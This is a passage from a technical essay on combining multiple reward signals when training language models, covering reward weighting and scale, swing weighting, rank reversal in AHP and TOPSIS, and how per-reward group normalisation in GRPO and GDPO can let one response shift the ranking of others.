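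In a third run, Ban and colleagues rescaled the answer to each question separately and summed the results. This gave faithfulness more influence on prompts with more questions, and the prompts had a median of 17 questions and a maximum of 70. This version lost to the one with a single rescaled faithfulness score by 47.2% to 52.8%. A developer who sums answers this way and writes more questions for some prompts can raise an objective's effective weight on those prompts without changing its assigned weight.

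### Weights and ranges

Decision analysts faced this problem long before reward models existed, so they tie each weight to the range of its criterion. *Multi-criteria analysis* compares criteria with thermometers. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales both include the values 0 to 100, but a change of one Celsius degree equals a change of 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees. A weight is the conversion rate between the units of two criteria, so nobody can choose it from the criteria's names alone.

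Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, make the stronger claim that importance weights have no mathematical definition. They collect similar warnings from textbooks going back to 1976. They also report that their students say they understand the idea but then go back to weighting by importance.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the example of a car buyer who puts 70% of the weight on price and divides the rest equally between fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The usual procedure scales each criterion so that the worst car gets 0 and the best gets 10, so a $200 difference in price becomes a difference of 10 points. The cheapest car then beats the most expensive by 7.0 to 3.0, although the expensive one is clearly better on everything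 else.

Swing weighting is the standard remedy. The analyst asks people to imagine an option at the bottom of every scale and say which single move from bottom to top they would value most. That move gets 100 points. People then judge every other move against it, so a move worth half as much gets 50. In the group version the manual describes, participants write their numbers without discussion, reveal them, and ask those with the highest and lowest to explain. The decision-maker, or a small group acting for the decision-maker, then sets the weight.

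Applying this to reward models requires a top and a bottom, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. A developer could supply them with pairs of example responses to the same prompt. For safety, one response might contain usable instructions for making poison gas and the other none, with the two equally helpful. For helpfulness, one might be useless and the other excellent, with the two equally safe. People would then judge what each improvement is worth, call it $v_k$, without seeing any scores. The developer would run each reward model on its own pair, repeat this over many prompts, and divide by the average gap:

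$$w_k = \frac{v_k}{\overline{r_k(\text{top}) - r_k(\text{bottom})}}$$

If training had tripled the model's scores, the score gap between the two responses in a pair would triple and the weight would fall to a third, so the effective weight would stay the same. The arbitrary constant for each prompt also cancels, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. This adaptation follows from the mathematics of the weighted sum but still needs testing on real reward models.

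Suppose the average gap is 6 points for helpfulness and 4 for safety, and people value the improvements at 60 and 100. The weights are then 10 per point of helpfulness and 25 per point of safety. In the running example, B beats A by 47.5 to 42.5. Tripling the safety scores would not change this result, because the safety weight would fall to a third. If people had valued the helpfulness improvement at 90, A would have won by 57.5 to 52.5. The outcome now depends on how people value the two improvements, which is a judgement they can defend.

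People make these judgements imperfectly. Monat reviews experiments on whether people lower a weight enough when a criterion's range shrinks, using an index where 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. In one study, the index was 0.12 for direct questions about importance, 0.62 for swing weighting, and between 0.63 and 0.78 for questions about explicit trade-offs. In the car example, an adjustment of 0.62 still leaves the cheapest car ranked first, by 5.07 to 4.94, whereas full adjustment puts the most expensive first, by 8.21 to 1.79. A developer could check for this problem by repeating the exercise with a milder pair of safety examples. If people still value the improvement at 100, they are probably responding to the word "safety" and not to the change they were shown.

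The method also assumes that every point within the range matters equally. But Bradley-Terry scores measure agreement among annotators, so a point near the dangerous end may matter far more than one near the safe end. The rule is also still compensatory, so with the weights above, 10 points of helpfulness would offset the entire move from a safe answer to gas instructions.

### Equal weights, unequal influence

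The effective weight determines how two criteria trade off for a given pair of responses. A criterion's influence on the ranking of a whole set also depends on how the criteria vary together. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) examined six composite indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. The stated weights often differed greatly from the variables' actual influence. In many cases, because of correlations in the data, no set of non-negative weights could give the variables the influence that the index developers had declared.

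*Purely analytic composites* (2026) explains why giving all criteria the same spread doesn't give them equal influence on the total. A criterion's contribution to the variance of the total includes its covariance with the other criteria. Suppose three reward models, for helpfulness, correctness and safety, have equal spread and equal weights. If the first two have a correlation of 0.8 and safety is uncorrelated with both, safety contributes 22% of the variance instead of a third. If safety instead has a correlation of −0.3 with each of the others, its share falls to 12%. Where safety conflicts with helpfulness, adding a second model that mostly measures helpfulness can therefore leave safety with very little influence on the total.

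The most detailed measurements of unequal influence come from a study of rubrics, which are lists of criteria for judging a response. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had one language model judge every criterion. They asked the model whether the response met the criterion, and used the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" as the score. They did not study separately trained reward models, so their results apply to such models only by analogy.

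Fan and colleagues define a criterion's reward gain, $\Delta_k$, as its average score for responses that truly satisfy it minus its average score for responses that don't. A criterion with weight $w_k$ then has an effective coefficient of $w_k \Delta_k$. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains had a mean of 22.0 and a standard deviation of about 9.3. With equal weights, a criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above the mean therefore counts about two and a half times as much as one whose gain is one standard deviation below.

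The researchers split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts. Let K be the number of criteria, $\bar\Delta$ the average gain, $S_i$ the number of criteria that response i satisfies, and $t_k$ equal to 1 if only i satisfies criterion k, −1 if only j does, and 0 otherwise:

$$R_i - R_j = \underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i - S_j)}{K}}_{B} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)\,t_k}_{G} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})}_{E}$$

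B is the difference that would remain if all gains were equal, G is the effect of unequal gains, and E is the effect of the judge's deviations from its typical scores. For example, take three criteria with gains of 12, 3 and 3. Response i satisfies the last two and response j satisfies only the first, so i should rank higher. B is 2 but G is −4, so j scores 2 points higher when E is 0.

The raw scores ranked pairs more accurately when G was positive. On the PointRubric dataset, they correctly ranked 99.00% of pairs with positive G and 86.44% of pairs with negative G. With a stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 98.08% and 94.25%.

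Equalising the gains using the true labels made the rankings worse. The share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.30% to 70.26% with Mistral-7B, and from 36.99% to 21.95% on a second dataset with the stronger judge. This happened because dividing a criterion's scores by its gain also divides their errors. An error of 3 points becomes 0.25 on a criterion with a gain of 12, but 1.0 on a criterion with a gain of 3, which is as much as satisfying the criterion adds to the score. Something similar could happen with reward models, because noisy labels shrink a model's scores, and scaling those scores back up would also amplify the model's errors.

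Their own remedy, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores instead. For each prompt, it pools the scores of all responses on all criteria and splits them into a low and a high cluster. It takes the median of each cluster, moves any score outside the two medians to the nearer one, and then averages. The share of exact rankings on PointRubric rose from 75.30% to 77.22% with Mistral-7B, and on the second dataset from 36.99% to 42.12% with the stronger judge. Training a policy with GRPO raised its average score on a writing benchmark from 43.32 to 45.83 with raw scores and to 52.24 with clipped scores.

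Clipping did not improve the ranking in every test. On PointRubric's separate test split, the stronger judge's raw scores ranked 81.57% of groups correctly and its clipped scores 81.00%. Clipping only the high scores did almost as well as clipping both ends, with 1,004 of 1,964 groups correct compared with 1,007. The main tests counted a ranking as correct if responses that satisfied more criteria came first, so a safety criterion had the same weight as one about style.

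Clipping doesn't remove the dependence on scale when reward models are trained separately. In the running example, A leads 4.0 to 2.5 after clipping and before averaging, but tripling the safety scores makes B win 5.0 to 4.5. Shifting one model's scores now matters too, because the clipping interval is shared. If the safety model had scored both responses 20 points lower, A's lead would have shrunk from 1.5 points to 0.5, whereas the same shift would not change the lead in a plain sum. Pooling scores makes sense when one judge answers the same kind of question about every criterion, but separately trained reward models have no common zero or unit.

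## Rank reversal in multi-criteria decision analysis

Rank reversal often comes from candidate-set normalisation, which rescales each criterion using the scores of the options being compared. Adding or removing an option then changes the criteria's effective weights. Analysts have argued since 1983 over whether the resulting reversals are a flaw.

### Belton and Gear's example

The argument over rank reversal began with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book. People compare options two at a time and say how many times better one is than the other. The method turns these ratios into scores, divides each criterion's scores by their total so that they add up to 1, and takes a weighted sum.

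In 1983, Valerie Belton and Tony Gear published an example with three options and three equally weighted criteria. The ratios correspond to these scores:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 18 |

Dividing by the totals and averaging puts B first, with C far behind at 0.08:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{11}+\tfrac{9}{11}+\tfrac{8}{18}\right) = 0.45 \qquad B = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{9}{11}+\tfrac{1}{11}+\tfrac{9}{18}\right) = 0.47$$

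Belton and Gear then added a fourth option, D, an exact copy of B. The totals rise to 20, 12 and 27, and A moves ahead:

$$A = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{9}{12}+\tfrac{8}{27}\right) = 0.37 \qquad B = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{9}{20}+\tfrac{1}{12}+\tfrac{9}{27}\right) = 0.29$$

The cause is the divisor. If $x_{ik}$ is option i's score on criterion k, its combined score is

$$V_i = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{T_k}\,x_{ik}, \qquad T_k = \sum_j x_{jk}$$

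so criterion k has an effective weight of $w_k/T_k$, and $T_k$ depends on every option present. The copy of B adds 9 points to the total for criterion 1, where B is strong, but only 1 point to the total for criterion 2, where A is strong. A point on criterion 1 used to count as much as a point on criterion 2, and now it counts 60% as much. A copy of A would have had the opposite effect and widened B's lead from 0.02 to 0.10. Under this rule, duplicates hurt the option they duplicate. As with any other change of scale, they can't put a dominated option ahead of the one that dominates it.

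Belton and Gear proposed dividing each score by the highest score on that criterion instead of the total. Adding a copy leaves the highest score unchanged, so B stays ahead. But Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas replied in 1984 that this version could also reverse rankings, as Aires and Ferreira (2018) recount in *The Rank Reversal Problem in Multi-Criteria Decision Making*. This happens when an added option raises the maximum on a criterion. With A, B and C alone, B leads by 0.70 to 0.67. Adding an option that scores 12, 1 and 1 puts A ahead by 0.66 to 0.62, although the added option comes third with 0.41.

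Multiplying the scores avoids the problem. A's scores multiply to 72 and B's to 81, and dividing a whole column by any positive number divides both products by that number, so their order doesn't change. This is why the multiplicative version of the AHP doesn't reverse when the options change. Multiplying needs positive scores with a meaningful zero, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't supply. Exponentiating the scores would make them positive, but the weighted product would then rank responses exactly as a weighted sum of the original scores does. With fixed weights and no normalisation, that sum is already immune to this kind of reversal.

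The literature that Aires and Ferreira review contains conflicting results. In a 1998 simulation by Zanakis and colleagues, adding an option never caused a reversal under a simple weighted sum, but in 2009 Wang and Luo gave an example where it did. A weighted sum alone can't produce such a reversal, so the results probably differ because the studies normalised the scores differently.

### Kinds of reversal

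Aires and Ferreira reviewed 130 articles published between 1980 and 2015 and distinguished five types of rank reversal. Two of them concern transitivity, the property that if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C.

| Type | Change to the problem | What goes wrong |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Add or remove an irrelevant option | The final order of the options changes |
| 2 | Replace an option that isn't the best with a worse one | A different option becomes the best |
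| 3 | Add or remove an irrelevant option | The preferences stop being transitive |
| 4 | Split the problem into smaller ones | The smaller rankings conflict with the overall ranking |
| 5 | Remove a criterion on which all options score the same | The final order of the options changes |

Belton and Gear's numbers also produce the second type of reversal. With all four options present, A ranks first. C is worse than D on two criteria and no better on the other. If we replace D with a second copy of C, the criterion totals become 12, 12 and 19, and B beats A by 0.44 to 0.42.

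The fifth type can occur when criteria are arranged in groups and one on which every option ties is removed. That criterion adds the same amount to every total, but reassigning its weight within its group can change the ranking. Suppose quality carries half the weight, split equally between accuracy and spelling, and safety carries the other half. A scores 0.60 on accuracy and 0.42 on safety, B scores 0.40 and 0.58, and they tie on spelling. B leads by 0.03. If an analyst drops spelling and gives its weight to accuracy, A leads by 0.02. Sharing that weight among all the remaining criteria in proportion to their existing weights would have kept B ahead. *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals* (2004) treats this case and the case of the copy together, and avoids both by linking the weights to the normalisation.

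A reversal can occur even when the options and criteria stay the same. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, use an exercise in which astronauts compared 20 features of a planned lunar station in pairs. NASA's analysts recorded "more important" as a ratio of 2. With that ratio, trash removal ranks just above a room table among the first six features, by 0.163 to 0.162. If the same answers are recorded with a ratio of 6, the table ranks higher, by 0.147 to 0.137. The reversal comes from the eigenvector calculation that the AHP uses to turn ratios into scores. Mazurek and Calvo prove that another calculation, the geometric mean of each option's ratios, can't produce this kind of reversal.

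The number of articles about a method is a poor guide to how often it reverses rankings. Of the 130 articles, 99 dealt with the AHP and only three specifically with TOPSIS, another widely used method. TOPSIS reverses rankings on the same example.

### Distance from an ideal

TOPSIS, short for Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution, ranks options by their distance from two imaginary ones. The ideal point combines the best score on every criterion, and the anti-ideal point combines the worst. Anagnostopoulou, Sotiropoulos and Tserpes (2024), in *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts*, give the steps. When higher scores are better on every criterion, the analyst first divides each score by the length of its column and multiplies by the weight:

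$$y_{ik} = w_k\,\frac{x_{ik}}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_{jk}^2}}$$

The largest $y_{ik}$ in each column gives the ideal point $y^{+}$, and the smallest gives the anti-ideal point $y^{-}$. The analyst then measures the straight-line distance from each option to both points and computes its closeness to the ideal:

$$d_i^{\pm} = \sqrt{\sum_k \big(y_{ik} - y_k^{\pm}\big)^2}, \qquad c_i = \frac{d_i^{-}}{d_i^{+} + d_i^{-}}$$

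The option with the highest $c_i$ wins. On Belton and Gear's three options, with equal weights, B wins by 0.556 to 0.544. Adding the copy of B puts A ahead by 0.61 to 0.48.

The best raw score on every criterion is still 9 and the worst is still 1, so the divisor alone causes this reversal. The copy raises the sum of squares from 83 to 164 for criterion 1, but only from 83 to 84 for criterion 2. In other cases, a new option can also set a new best or worst score, which moves the ideal or anti-ideal point and changes every option's distance from it.

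The repair is to fix the scale before looking at the options, a form of fixed-reference normalisation. In a variant called R-TOPSIS, the analyst chooses a lower bound $\ell_k$ and an upper bound $u_k$ for each criterion and rescales with those:

$$n_{ik} = \frac{x_{ik} - \ell_k}{u_k - \ell_k}$$

The ideal and anti-ideal points are then the bounds rather than the best and worst scores among the alternatives. With bounds of 0 and 10 on all three criteria, B beats A by 0.58 to 0.57, and adding or removing other alternatives, including copies, cannot change either number.

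However, the analyst has to choose the bounds, which act as weights. If the analyst raises the upper bound on criterion 1 from 10 to 20 and leaves the others alone, A wins by 0.55 to 0.49. Bounds also fail when an option falls outside them. With an upper bound of 10, a score of 12 is as far from the ideal as a score of 8, so the method partly penalises an option for being too good. Widening the bounds to fit the new option would bring back the dependence on which options are present.

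Anagnostopoulou and colleagues ranked nine designs for an aircraft fuselage panel on ten criteria. Ordinary TOPSIS and R-TOPSIS gave the same ranking except in sixth and seventh place. Of the three normalisations the researchers compared, TOPSIS's usual one gave the most stable weights when the data changed randomly. But a 2011 study that Aires and Ferreira review attributes most of TOPSIS's reversals to that same normalisation, so stability under noise is weak evidence of stability when the set of options changes.

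### Testing for reversals

Nobody can check a decision method against the right answer, because for most decisions the right answer is unknown. Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008), in *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods*, therefore test whether a method agrees with itself. ELECTRE is a family of methods that compare options in pairs, and the two versions they examined failed all three of their tests:

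1. Replace an option that isn't the best with a worse one. The best option should stay the best.
2. Split the problem into all possible pairs, and rank each pair with the same method and weights. The results should be transitive.
3. Combine the pairwise results into one ranking. It should match the ranking of the full problem.

On Belton and Gear's four options, the AHP passes the second test but fails the third. When it scores the options two at a time, B and D tie, both beat A, and all three beat C. These results are transitive and rank A third, but the AHP ranks A first when it scores all four options together.

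Methods fail the second test because they normalise each pair of options separately. If a method sets the worse option on each criterion to 0 and the better one to 1, then in a two-option problem each criterion gives its whole weight to whichever option is ahead, however small the gap. With three options that score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on equally weighted criteria, the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

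Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, turned the three tests into open-source software. They used TOPSIS to rank nine cryptocurrencies on six measures of return and risk. Bitcoin stayed first no matter how they worsened the others, but the pairwise comparisons contained a cycle: BNB beat Litecoin, Litecoin beat Ether, and Ether beat BNB.

They then audited 27 worked examples from 20 published methods. Each method's developers had chosen the examples to demonstrate it, so the failures are hard to dismiss as artificial.

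| Test | Examples that passed | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| The winner survives when other options get worse | 26 of 27 | 96.3% |
| Pairwise results are transitive | 23 of 27 | 85.2% |
| The ranking rebuilt from pairs matches the original | 14 of 27 | 51.9% |

The first result is less reassuring than it looks because the audit tested only small changes. The software worsens an option by random amounts no larger than its gap to the next option on each criterion. The audit didn't test adding copies or making much larger changes, such as replacing D with a second copy of C.

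The third result overstates the problem for anyone who cares only about the winner, because a single swap near the bottom of the ranking counts as a failure. Cutting the problem to two options is also an extreme change for a method that normalises using the options present. Of the 13 examples that failed, four had also failed the second test. In the other nine, the pairwise results were transitive but disagreed with the full ranking. Cabral and colleagues trace this pattern to methods that compute divisors or ideal points from all the options, which is also the cause in Belton and Gear's example.

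### Is a reversal a fault?

In *The Legitimacy of Rank Reversal*, their 1984 reply to Belton and Gear, Saaty and Vargas argued that a new option can change the decision itself, so the order of the old options may reasonably change too. For example, a fashionable hat may lose its appeal when the shop displays ten identical ones. The decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who switches from salmon to steak on learning that the restaurant also serves frogs' legs, which the diner takes as a sign of a skilled kitchen.

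An exact copy gives no new information about quality, so only scarcity, as in the hat example, could justify the reversal in Belton and Gear's case. But if scarcity matters, an analyst could add it as a criterion. Dividing by the total lowers the value of B's strengths whether or not anyone cares about scarcity. Saaty, in *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, accepts that adding an option must not change the ranking of independent options unless it changes the criteria or the judgements. The copy of B changes neither, so defending the reversal requires claiming that B and its copy are not independent. That might be true of hats, but it is hard to see why it would be true of two identical responses when the user will see only one.

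Saaty later offered both versions of the AHP. One divides each score by the total, for cases where options depend on one another. The other divides by the best score, as Belton and Gear had proposed. The analyst must then decide whether copies of an option should affect the ranking, a choice the original method didn't offer. Saaty also argued that reversals are rare. In simulations by Buede and Maxwell in 1995, when options were added or removed, the AHP's results differed only occasionally from those of value theory, a method that doesn't produce reversals. TOPSIS results differed more often. But a low average rate doesn't rule out frequent reversals when many of the options are near-duplicates.

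The American decision analyst James Dyer took the opposite view in 1990. He saw the reversals as violations of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that the order of two options depend only on those two. He argued that the weights and scores need to be "normalized with respect to the same range of alternative values". In the example, the equal weights were set for totals of 11, 11 and 18, but after the copy of B was added, the AHP applied them to totals of 20, 12 and 27. Scaling each weight by the growth in its total gives weights of about 41%, 25% and 34%, and B leads again by 0.32 to 0.31.

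This correction makes the two rankings consistent, but it doesn't prove that B is better, because it assumes that equal weights were right for the original three options. If people chose equal weights only because the criteria sounded equally important, those weights fit the set of four just as well, and A would be the consistent winner. Deciding between A and B would require something like swing weighting.

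In *A Note on the Paper, "Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives"* (2009), Figueira and ELECTRE's creator, Roy, reject the idea behind the tests. They argue that a decision method helps people build a preference rather than uncover a true ranking that already exists. On this view, an unstable result may show that the data can't separate two options. They also see intransitive results as a weakness "only if we impose a priori" that preferences must be transitive.

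That is a reasonable way to read a near-tie such as B's original 0.02 lead over A. But the copy puts A ahead by 0.08, and with nine copies A's score would be more than twice B's. The analyst would see a clear result, although the evidence about A and B was as close as before. Even if no true ranking exists, the number of copies is a poor reason to prefer A. Figueira and Roy were defending ELECTRE, not the AHP, so this limits how far their argument extends but doesn't refute it.

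In *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, Kazibudzki (2022) instead disputes the evidence, arguing that examples are erroneous if they treat scores from pairwise comparisons as exact, because those scores are only estimates. This objection is fair for a lead of 0.02, but larger leads can also reverse. If A's score on criterion 3 were 5 instead of 8, B would start ahead by 0.50 to 0.41, and adding a copy of B would still put A ahead by 0.34 to 0.30.

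Some methods compare options with one another on purpose. In *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making*, Hamel and Kostner (2024) score each option by how many options it equals or beats, itself included, under the weights that are worst for it. They consider reversals useful because an analyst can trace them to a cause, such as an option beating many similar rivals. On Belton and Gear's three options, A and B both score 2. Adding a copy of B that is very slightly worse on every criterion raises B's score to 3 and leaves A's at 2, so the near-copy helps B here but hurts it under the AHP. Anyone who wants duplicates to affect a ranking still has to explain whether they should help or hurt the option they resemble.

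## Normalising reward scores within a group of responses

Developers who train a language model on several rewards often rescale each reward by its spread among the responses to a prompt. This candidate-set normalisation removes the arbitrary scale of each reward model's scores, but it also allows the kind of rank reversal that Belton and Gear described.

### Summing first or normalising first

With several rewards, plain GRPO adds them into a total $R_i = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(i)$ for each response i and then normalises the totals within the group. When we compare two responses' advantages, the group mean cancels:

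$$A_i - A_j = \frac{R_i - R_j}{\sigma_R}$$

Dividing by $\sigma_R$, the standard deviation of the totals, preserves their order, just as it does with a single reward. GRPO therefore avoids this kind of reversal, but it keeps the weighted sum's dependence on scale. For two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the formula in *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) gives correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, so training nearly ignores the first reward.

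Their remedy is to normalise each reward within the group and then add the results. GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimization, uses the same rule, with an extra step at the end. If $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on reward k, a response's combined score is:

$$S_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k(i) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S_i - S_j = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\,\big(r_k(i) - r_k(j)\big)$$

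Multiplying all of reward k's scores by a positive number multiplies both the gap and $\sigma_k$ by that number, so it cancels. Adding a constant to every score changes neither. The order therefore no longer depends on any reward's scale or shift, as Ichihara and colleagues prove. But each reward's effective weight is now $w_k/\sigma_k$, and $\sigma_k$ depends on every response in the group. Here $\sigma_k$ plays the same role as the column total in Belton and Gear's example.

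*RVPO* points out that normalising also cancels any weight the developer has already multiplied into a pass-or-fail reward, so a criterion marked as essential counts no more than an optional one. GDPO avoids this by applying its weights after normalising.

GDPO's extra step normalises the combined scores again, across all responses to all prompts in the training batch:

$$\hat S_i = \frac{S_i - m}{s + \epsilon}$$

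The batch mean m, the batch standard deviation s and the small constant ε are the same for every response, so this step divides every gap between responses by the same positive number and preserves their order. It doesn't change the sign of any advantage either, because the scores in each group average zero, so m is zero. The step does change the strength of training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that with one reward and B groups, of which only M contain any variation, it multiplies the advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$. If all the responses within a group are tied in three quarters of the groups, the advantages in the other groups double. The NVIDIA researchers who developed GDPO found that some runs failed to converge without this step.

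### How a third response can decide between two

In the running example, response A scores 3.0 on helpfulness and 0.5 on safety, and response B scores 1.0 and 1.5. If the group contains only these two, the better response on each reward gets a z-score of +1, meaning it is one standard deviation above the group mean, and the worse one gets −1. With equal weights, A and B tie because, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, dividing by the standard deviation of two scores keeps only the sign of their difference.

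Adding a third response breaks the tie, and which way it breaks depends on what the third response is like.

| Group | Effective weight of helpfulness | Effective weight of safety | A's lead, GDPO | A's lead, GRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B only | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| With a very unsafe response (1, −4) | 1.06 | 0.42 | 1.70 | 0.35 |
| With a very unhelpful response (−5, 0.5) | 0.29 | 2.12 | −1.53 | 0.28 |

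These standard deviations use the number of responses as the divisor. Some software uses one less, which shrinks every z-score in a group by the same factor without changing the order.

The very unsafe response raises the standard deviation of the safety scores from 0.5 to 2.39. B is still one point safer than A, but that point now counts for about a fifth as much, so A wins. The very unhelpful response likewise raises the standard deviation of the helpfulness scores, so B wins. Under GRPO, A leads in all three groups.

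The first case is a particular concern for safety because a single very unsafe sample weakens the safety criterion for all the other responses in its group, and such samples are most likely on prompts where safety matters most. If the third response scored −40 on safety instead of −4, B's lead on that criterion would fall from 0.42 to 0.05, while the unsafe response's own safety z-score would fall only from −1.39 to −1.41. In a group of n responses, no z-score can fall below $-\sqrt{n-1}$, which limits the penalty for even a catastrophic answer. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives the matching limit for the other convention, $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$.

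In this example, the damage to policy training is partial. The third response is far worse than A or B, so both keep positive advantages and training reinforces both. But it favours A when the third response is very unsafe (1.90 for A, 0.20 for B) and B when the third response is very unhelpful (0.27 for A, 1.81 for B). In best-of-n selection with the same normalisation, the third response would determine which answer the user sees.

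### What GDPO's experiments found

NVIDIA's researchers argue mainly that GRPO discards information by summing rewards before normalising them; scale was a lesser concern. Suppose two responses can each earn two pass-or-fail rewards. GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, while GDPO assigns a gap twice as large in the second case. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, extend the argument to continuous rewards for image captions. They prove that if the rest of the group is fixed, a response's advantage under GRPO depends only on its total reward.

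It is less clear that this is a fault. If the weights express what a developer wants, two responses with equal totals are equally good and should get equal advantages. GDPO can separate them according to how common each kind of success is in the group. Suppose four responses each pass exactly one of three checks. Two pass the first, one passes the second and one passes the third. GRPO gives all four an advantage of zero. Before the batch step, GDPO gives −0.15 to the two that passed the first check and +0.15 to the others, and a developer would need some reason to prefer the rarer success. One example in *GDPO* doesn't work with equal weights. Three responses earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, and *GDPO* says they should get non-zero advantages. But two rewards that always add up to 1 have exactly opposite z-scores, so the z-scores sum to zero for every response.

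The experimental results mostly favour GDPO. In the tool-calling task, models learned to call software functions. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, either 0 or 1, checked the format. The figures are averages over five runs. In the mathematics task, models were rewarded for answering correctly and for staying within 4,000 tokens, the units of text a language model processes. The table gives the mathematics results for AIME, a difficult competition.

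| Task and model | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.88% | 30.18% | 32.81% |
| | Correct format | 4.74% | 76.33% | 80.66% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 31.90% | 39.20% | 40.87% |
| | Correct format | 58.37% | 81.64% | 82.23% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
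| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| AIME, Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On AIME, both methods shortened answers but lost some accuracy, GDPO less than GRPO. The differences were smaller on easier benchmarks, and GRPO was slightly ahead on a few. When training the smallest mathematics model, GRPO became unstable after about 400 steps, whereas GDPO kept improving.

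It's hard to say how much of the gain comes from the changed order within groups. When the researchers removed the standard deviation from GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter tool-calling model never learned the format and scored 0% on it. That change leaves the order within each group as it was, so the failure must have come from the strength of the updates. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, add to the doubt. Their method keeps GRPO's order and changes only the number that divides all the advantages in a group. They compared it with both other methods on coding tasks, using the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks:

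| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO matched GRPO except on the largest model, and CorrGRPO beat both at every model size. But CorrGRPO still adds the raw rewards, so a developer using it has to scale them correctly.

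Most of these rewards are automatic checks rather than learned reward models. There is less evidence on learned models, but it suggests that separate normalisation helps when scales differ. Ban and colleagues used GDPO to train a second image model, FLUX.1-dev, on a Bradley-Terry reward and a checklist of the prompt's requirements. The Bradley-Terry score rose by 3.5% and faithfulness to the prompt by 10.5%, whereas training on either reward alone lowered the other. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a preference model with several dimensions and normalises each one separately. Using one mean and standard deviation for all dimensions instead cut the trained model's win rate by about four percentage points and made its responses 400 to 500 tokens longer.

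Ichihara and colleagues combined a learned reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. With a Qwen model, GRPO raised the reward model's average score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length reward from 0.42 to 0.36. Normalising the two rewards separately gave final scores of 5.51 and 0.44. This stopped one reward from overwhelming the other, but the policy also learned almost nothing from the reward model. The researchers think the policy should stay near its starting point when two important rewards conflict, which is defensible, though not every developer would agree.

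### Why changing the weights had little effect

NVIDIA's researchers also tested whether a developer can set priorities by adjusting the reward weights. They kept the weight on correct answers at 1 and lowered the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. At length weights of 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 under GDPO. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. The researchers attribute this to the difference in difficulty, since writing a shorter answer is much easier than solving a competition problem. In the equal-weight runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, both methods reached a full length score within about 100 steps.

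Under GDPO, the normalisation may have contributed. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers in a group are correct, and one of the correct answers is the only one that is too long. The gap between a correct and an incorrect answer is 2 standard deviations, but the gap between a short and an overlong answer is 4.13, because only one answer is overlong. With a length weight of 0.5, the long correct answer still ranks below the short incorrect ones, by 0.07. With a weight of 0.25, it ranks above them by 0.97. This effect can't explain the similar result for GRPO, where any length weight below 1 puts the correct answer ahead.

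A better solution was to pay the easier reward only when the harder one is met. In general, let $r_l$ be the reward with priority and t a threshold, and let I equal 1 if $r_l$ is at least t and 0 if it is lower. The conditioned version of reward k is then:

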